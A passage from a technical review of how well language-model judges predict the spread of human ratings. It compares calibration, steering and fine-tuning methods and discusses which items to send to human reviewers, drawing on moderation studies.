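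ChaosNLI is the best evidence, because its 100 ratings per item reduce the noise to a few hundredths. Fine-tuning lowered the distance on this dataset from 0.371 to 0.184. That is a real improvement over an untrained judge, but the remaining error is still large, about the same as predicting 83/17 for an item that splits 60/40. Fine-tuning used items with five ratings each, so the improvement didn't require 100 ratings per item.

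The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. Under KL divergence, steering did worse than Dirichlet calibration on 8 of the 14 benchmarks in one run. The corrections worsened some predictions that were already accurate.

Better distributions did help with ordinary scores. The correlation between the judge's expected score and the mean human rating rose from 0.449 to 0.579 with steering and to 0.630 with fine-tuning. On two benchmarks, combining the steered judge with human ratings of 10% of the items gave estimates for the whole set as precise as those from about 38% more human ratings.

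### New tasks and small budgets

A developer would like to correct a judge once and use it everywhere. Lyu and colleagues tried this on seven benchmarks with five-point scales by fitting each method on one benchmark and testing it on the others. The table gives the average ranked probability score, where lower is better. An uncorrected judge scored 1.096:

| Method | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another | Share of the improvement kept |
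|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.489 | 0.732 | 60% |
| Steering | 0.473 | 0.850 | 39% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.450 | 0.786 | 48% |

The simplest method transfers best, although all three lose much of their benefit on a new task. Transfer from ratings of summaries' fluency to ratings of their consistency worked almost perfectly, probably because both sets of ratings are heavily concentrated at 5. In other cases, transfer made the judge worse than it had been without correction. The methods seem to learn mostly how people use the scale on one task, rather than what people disagree about in general.

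Each new task therefore needs its own ratings, though perhaps not many. With 100 training items, Dirichlet calibration came within 0.011 of its score with the full training data on all three benchmarks tested. Fine-tuning needs more items. On DynaSent, a collection of sentences that people label by sentiment, fine-tuning was slightly worse than Dirichlet calibration with 100 items (0.510 against 0.501, where lower is better) but clearly better with 1,000 (0.451 against 0.491).

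Every method had access to more human ratings than these budgets suggest, because it could also use the full validation set to choose its settings. For DynaSent, that added 3,707 items with five ratings each.

The approaches also need different kinds of access to the judge:

| Approach | Ratings | Access | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet calibration | About 100 items from the task, plus some for validation | Probabilities for every label | Can't separate items on which the judge's output is the same |
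| Fine-tuning on shares (Chen and colleagues) | Several per item, on hundreds or thousands of items | The model's parameters | How much it adds on pairs of chatbot answers |
| Reinforcement learning (Li and colleagues) | One per item, on 50,000 items | The model's parameters | Whether it predicts human splits |
| Steering (Lyu and colleagues) | Several per item, on hundreds or thousands of items | Hidden states and gradients | Poor transfer to new tasks |

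Steering trains at most 115,000 parameters, while fine-tuning trains 10.1 million, but steering isn't reliably faster. On ChaosNLI it took 238 minutes, compared with 111 for fine-tuning. Steering also adds some computation to every judgment.

### Stronger judges

The judges these groups trained are all small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It is unclear whether larger models need less correction. Chen and colleagues report that more capable models are naturally closer to human distributions, and GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini on all four of their datasets. But untrained Llama-3.1-8B was closer to the human ratings than GPT-4o on three of the four, although it picked the majority label on only 65% of the SNLI items, compared with 85.5% for GPT-4o.

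Llama probably scored well on KL divergence because it was less certain. A stronger judge can be right more often and still overestimate how much people agree with it. In the emotion study, too, the small Qwen3-8B was closer to the raters than GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5.

Lyu and colleagues provide a more direct comparison by testing two sizes of the same model. On the ten benchmarks that both sizes completed, the mean distance was 0.567 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.551 for Qwen2.5-14B before any correction, and 0.340 and 0.336 after steering. Doubling the size made almost no difference, though results from a 14-billion-parameter model are weak evidence about the largest models.

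Developers who use a commercial judge usually can't access its hidden states or parameters, so they can't steer it and often can't fine-tune it, but they may be able to get its probabilities. In Wang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, which is more than enough for a five-point scale. The best-supported option is then to collect several human ratings for each of a few hundred items from the task, fit a Dirichlet calibration to some of the items, and use the rest to check whether the corrected probabilities are more spread out on items that divide people.

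## Which items to send to humans

Suppose the developer in the 100-item example lets the judge decide every item on which its confidence is at least 0.8, and sends the rest to a human. The judge knows exactly how the pool splits on each item and always picks A. The number of items it sends still depends on what she asked it to predict:

| What the judge predicts | Confidence on the 60/40 items | Items sent, out of 100 |
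|---|---|---|
| A random rater's choice | 0.60 | 50 |
| The majority of three raters | 0.648 | 50 |
| The majority of 17 raters | just over 0.80 | 0 |
| The majority of the whole pool | 1 | 0 |

If she instead escalates items on which the judge predicts a large gap between its forecast and the true split, she will also send none, because this judge has no such items. The guarantees in selective judging cover only the verdicts the judge gives. They don't show whether a human would do better on the items where it gives none, so they can't determine which policy is right.

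### What one human adds

When the judge correctly predicts that raters will split 60/40 on an item, its verdict of A matches a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time. If the developer lets one human decide instead, the verdict matches another rater only 52% of the time, which is how often two randomly chosen raters agree on such an item. Across all 100 items, sending the 50 split items to a human lowers the match rate from 80% to 76%.

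In general, if a share *p* of the pool prefers the majority label, replacing a known majority verdict with one rater's verdict loses

$$p - \bigl[p^2 + (1-p)^2\bigr] = (1-p)(2p-1)$$

Using one rater's label instead of the majority answer lowers the match rate with a random rater by 8 percentage points when raters split 60/40, and by a maximum of 12.5 points when they split 75/25. Adding raters helps only slowly. At 60/40, the majority of three raters matches a random rater 53% of the time, and even the majority of 101 matches just under 60% of the time.

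The guessing judge from earlier also reports 0.6, but its 0.6 is the probability that the raters all chose one label rather than all choosing the other. For that judge, using one human rating instead raises the match rate from 60% to 100%. A confidence threshold treats the two judges alike, although sending the item to a human lowers the match rate by 8 points in one case and raises it by 40 in the other.

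The 8-point loss occurs only if the human overrules the judge. If the developer instead adds the human's rating to the judge's evidence, the verdict on the 60/40 item stays A, so she has paid for a rating she didn't need.

### Four cases

The sensible action depends on whether the judge knows the rating distribution and on whether raters agree:

| | Raters agree | Raters split |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge knows the distribution** | Accept the verdict | Report the split, or refer the item to whoever sets the standard |
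| **Judge doesn't know it** | Buy one rating | Buy several ratings |

A policy team, a client or a medical director might set the standard. When they rule on a split item, they decide what the label should mean from then on, rather than estimate what most raters think.

The bottom row is harder to apply, because a developer who doesn't know the distribution may not know which column applies. One rating is enough if the judge has good evidence that raters agree with each other, but not of which label they agree on. If every possible split is equally likely, a forecast of 0.5 is typically off by 29 percentage points. The typical error falls to 24 points with one rating, 15 with five ratings and 12 with ten.

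Pairs of ratings on similar items can show whether raters usually agree or split on items of that kind. Without such pairs, a team can buy ratings for an item one at a time, but stopping too early can make a split item look unanimous. If unanimous items and 60/40 items are equally common, an item with two matching ratings still has a 34% chance of being split. After five matching ratings, the chance is 8%.

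### Lail's test on ChaosNLI

Lail tested whether epistemic uncertainty is a good guide to which items need more ratings. He had the judge from the dice experiment predict how the 100 raters would split on each of the 3,113 three-label items in ChaosNLI. He then let his model use 50 of each item's ratings and used the other 50 only to measure its error.

Each item started with between 0 and 10 ratings. Every escalation rule then chose 10% of the items, or 311, to receive more. Lail added up how much closer the estimated distributions came to the held-out ratings, using the same distance from 0 to 2 as for the dice, and averaged the totals over 200 random draws of the ratings:

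| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest ratings so far | 14.3 |
| Largest expected fall in squared error from one more rating | 12.7 |
| Largest expected squared error | 12.1 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty, from the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |
| Highest total uncertainty, after adding the ratings | 6.9 |

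Ranking items by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than ranking them by the judge's total uncertainty, which did no better than choosing at random. The judge's stated confidence was no more useful. It averaged 90.3 out of 100, although the judge's forecasts missed the raters' distribution by 0.458 on average, while two groups of 50 raters differed by only 0.158 (about 23 and 8 percentage points when halved). Stated confidence also had almost no relation to the error on individual items (a rank correlation of −0.13).

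Ranking items by total uncertainty worked even worse once the uncertainty was updated with the ratings. Suppose the judge predicts 90/10, that prediction carries the weight of five ratings, and six raters then split three to three. The total uncertainty nearly doubles, from 0.33 to 0.63 nats, so the item moves up the ranking. But the expected benefit of one more rating falls from 0.0050 to 0.0030, because the item now has much more evidence behind it.

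The second row of the table limits what the test can show. Lail's model is supposed to find the items on which the judge's predictions deserve less trust, which a rule that only counts ratings can't do. But on ChaosNLI, the fitted trust in the judge's prediction was equivalent to about five ratings for nearly every item. The total evidence on an item was about five plus the number of ratings it already had, so the model also ranked items largely by their number of ratings.

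In a two-label example, the number of ratings affects epistemic uncertainty much more than the prediction does. With a trust of five, a 60/40 prediction and no ratings, the uncertainty is 0.090 nats. Changing the prediction to 80/20 lowers it only to 0.084, but adding ten ratings that split 60/40 lowers it to 0.032. A developer with data like these could skip the model and send out the items with the fewest ratings. If every item had the same number of ratings, that rule could not distinguish between them, and a model with nearly constant trust would help little.

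The statistical evidence is also weaker than the 83% suggests. Lail planned only one comparison with total uncertainty as his main result. It used the third rule in the table, whose advantage of 4.5 was inconclusive (95% interval −2.2 to 9.4). The best rule had an advantage of 6.8 (1.7 to 11.9), but Lail compared several rules, and the best of several tends to look better than it is. Its lead over counting ratings was 0.7 (−6.3 to 7.1). With 20% of items escalated, its lead over total uncertainty grew to 12.8, while smaller budgets gave no clear result.

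Simulations suggest the full model would be worth having when trust varies enormously between items. In that case, ranking by total uncertainty fell 81 percentage points short of the best possible choice, almost as far as random choice (85 points), and counting ratings recovered only part of the loss. When items differed only in how many ratings they already had, ranking by total uncertainty fell 35 points short. But Lail generated the simulated items from his own model, which is the most favourable test the model could have.

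In a second simulation, Lail deliberately made his model wrong. When the judge's stated confidence was uninformative and the quality of its predictions varied with no outward sign, the advantage over total uncertainty shrank to about 4 points. A moderately good signal of how familiar each item was, from a source other than the judge, raised it to about 24. A real test would need human ratings of items that differ in how well the judge knows them, with enough ratings per item to measure the judge's error. Lail knows of no public dataset that has both.

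### Why disputed items may need people most

The 52% calculation treats the human as one more sample from the pool. But a moderator or policy lead can also hear an appeal, explain a decision, answer for it, and change the rule that caused the problem. On this view, developers should save their reviewers' time for items on which they know users are divided, because any verdict there imposes one group's judgment on another, and even an accurate forecast of the split doesn't give anyone the authority to decide.

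The worry is greatest when the outvoted side is a vulnerable minority. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) warns that majority votes on material from or about marginalised groups can leave out their perspectives and so reinforce existing harms. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the pool, and everyone in it calls an answer harmful, but only 5% of the other people do. The overall share is 14.5%, so the developer who withholds answers once 20% call them harmful would show this one.

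This example is also a reason not to use overall disagreement to decide which items to send to humans. A judge that predicts a random rater's choice would give "harmless" a probability of 0.855, which is above the 0.8 threshold, so the item would not be sent to a human. To protect the group, the developer needs a prediction of how its members would rate the answer, or a reviewer who knows what the answer would mean to them.

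A more practical reason to escalate split items is that the rubric may be faulty. If the same unclear phrase caused the disagreement on all 50 split items in the example, one person with authority over the rubric could settle them all with a single sentence.

Human moderators already spend a lot of time on disputes. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke et al., 2026) studied five years of moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities, many of them political or controversial. About one in seven of the 4.3 million actions belonged to cases in which moderators made opposite decisions about the same content. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of the disputed cases with a stated reason but only 5% of the undisputed ones, probably because moderators have to guess what the user intended. Complaints about moderators and their policies were another prominent theme. An automated verdict on such a complaint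 would have little legitimacy even if most moderators would agree with it.

Language models did badly on cases that humans had disputed among themselves. The best of six, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, was given each comment along with the community's rules. Its macro-F1, a balanced measure of accuracy, was 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and about 0.51 on disputed ones. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5 on a sample split evenly between approvals and removals, as this one was overall.

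But the low score doesn't show that human deliberation produces better decisions. Alipour and colleagues treat the last action in each case as correct, but when a comment is contested, the final decision may only reflect who acted last. When one human reversed another, the one who made the reversal had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. They interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues, but seniority also brings authority, and 51 days adds little expertise.

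Many of the disputes also had nothing to do with values. By one count in the paper, 87% of disputed cases began with a bot's action and ended with a human's, usually to restore something the bot had removed. By another count, bots were involved in only 46% of disputes, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. In one case, a keyword filter for racism removed a joke by a self-described "europoor" about keeping his body fat up until spring. One human can correct that kind of mistake without deliberation.

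### Finding conflicts of values

A developer who wants people to settle conflicts of values has to separate those conflicts from bot errors and missing context. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) look for such conflicts by running five copies of one model as moderators with different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each copy decides whether to keep or remove a post and explains why. If the explanations are similar but fewer than four of the five verdicts agree, Wawer and Chudziak treat the post as a likely conflict of values and propose sending it to a human.

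They tested the idea on 1,000 posts from a hate speech dataset that keeps each rater's labels:

| Models' reasons | Models' verdicts | Posts | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Mostly agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Mostly agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Disagree | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Disagree | 127 | 0.81 |

Human disagreement was highest where the method predicts. But most of the difference comes from whether the verdicts agree. When they don't, the similarity of the reasons accounts for only 0.08. Wawer and Chudziak consider posts like those in the second row suitable for automatic decisions, yet people disagreed about them a lot. With only 41 posts, that could be partly chance.

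The method ranked a post from the most disputed quarter above another post 72% of the time. Ranking only by how evenly the five verdicts split did so 66% of the time, and ranking by one copy's stated confidence did so 61% of the time. When all five copies had the same instructions, the method no longer beat a simpler measure of how much the explanations differed.

Wawer and Chudziak concede that they can't tell why people disagree. One post in the last row said that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying everything. The copies focused on harm and community norms chose to remove it, while those focused on free expression and the law chose to keep it. They could have split over values, or because the post never says who "these people" are. A reviewer who could see the rest of the conversation might find the decision easy. Nobody has yet tested the method with professional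 moderators.

### Abstaining when the crowd is split

A system can also abstain without claiming that a human would do better. *Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) compares a text classifier's probabilities with a second model's estimate of how a crowd would label the text, and abstains if the two are far apart. This form of the rule targets the classifier's errors about the crowd, not disagreement among raters. On an item that splits raters 60/40, a classifier that reports 0.95 would probably abstain, while one that reports 0.6 would give its verdict.

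They then add the entropy of the classifier's own probabilities, so that the system also abstains when both forecasts are close to an even split. On 312 test items from ChaosNLI, they measured how many items each rule could answer while still matching the majority label at a given rate:

| Rule | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 62% | 8% |
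| Distance from the estimated crowd | 71% | 35% |
| Distance plus entropy | 76% | 36% |

Most of the improvement comes from the distance alone, before entropy is added to penalize disagreement. Khurana and colleagues say adding entropy always helps, but it made their results worse on ANLI, another collection of sentence pairs. The method performed about as well as using the classifier's confidence on their main hate speech test, and better on three hate speech collections it had not trained on.

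The scores cover only the items the system answers. Khurana and colleagues point out that this kind of abstention assumes something more accurate handles the rest. A single human rater isn't more accurate on an item where raters are known to split 60/40. Abstaining makes more sense if the system then tells users that people disagree, or passes the item to someone who can decide what the standard should be.

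### Escalating likely mistakes

Moderation companies often have the simpler aim of catching mistakes before they cost money. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) train a small model to predict whether a language model's verdict will match the correct label. Its inputs include the language model's probabilities and stated confidence. The language model can also answer that the evidence or the definition is inconclusive.

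These two answers lead to different actions. Items with inconclusive evidence go to senior reviewers, while an inconclusive definition should lead the company to update its policy or retrain the model. This is close to the difference between needing a better-informed reviewer and needing a better rubric. Bachar and colleagues call uncertainty from inconclusive evidence aleatoric and uncertainty from an inconclusive definition epistemic, but in Lail's terms a gap in the policy can create aleatoric uncertainty. Bachar and colleagues' experiments show that the two answers help predict mistakes, but not that the flagged definitions had gaps.

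Bachar and colleagues tested their method on a public moderation dataset with GPT-4o-mini as the moderator. It escalated 148 of about 900 items, while the best simple confidence rule escalated 331. They report a cost of $38 for their method, $132 for the simple rule and $127 for trusting every verdict.

These costs exaggerate the benefit of escalation. The formula charges for each mistake that the system misses and also gives a credit for each one it catches, so it counts the same benefit twice. The published accuracy scores imply that the method caught about 105 of the 150 mistakes and the simple rule about 117. Counting a missed mistake as 1 and a review as 0.64, the ratio that Bachar and colleagues use, gives:

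| Policy | Mistakes missed | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every verdict | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Simple confidence rule | 33 | 331 | 245 |
| Bachar and colleagues' method | 45 | 148 | 140 |

The method is still far better than the simple rule, but only about 7% cheaper than having no reviewers. At these prices, a review saves money only if the verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. Escalation would be more worthwhile for a company whose mistakes cost more.

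The calculation also assumes that reviewers correct every mistake they see. That is reasonable when the model has missed something obvious in a video, but when raters split 60/40 on an item, a "mistake" may be only a difference of opinion with whoever supplied the label.

### Matching the reviewer to the purpose

These policies disagree about which items to escalate largely because they want different things from the human:

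| Policy | Purpose of escalation | Who should receive the item |
|---|---|---|
| Selective judging | Keep the remaining verdicts at a promised rate of agreement | The same kind of rater or panel that supplied the labels |
| Bachar and colleagues | Catch costly mistakes and find gaps in the policy | A reviewer more accurate than the model, or the policy team |
| Lail | Learn how the pool would rate the item | Raters drawn at random from the pool |
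| Khurana and colleagues | Avoid giving a verdict where the forecast is unreliable or people are split | Someone who can set the standard, if anyone |
| Wawer and Chudziak | Have a person settle conflicts of values | Someone accountable for the decision |

A developer can combine several of these purposes by keeping two queues. The first holds items on which the judge lacks evidence, and raters chosen at random from the pool label them. The second holds items on which raters are known to disagree and the consequences are serious, and it goes to the people responsible for the standard. Grouping these items by the disputed rule saves them from deciding the same question repeatedly. An item can move from the first queue to the second if its raters disagree.

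She should also record the rulings separately from ordinary ratings, because a ruling isn't a sample of opinion. Suppose the policy lead rules for A on all 50 split items, and the developer trains the judge on those rulings as if they were ordinary ratings. The judge will learn to output 1 instead of 0.6, and similar items will stop reaching the second queue even though 40% of users still disagree with the ruling.
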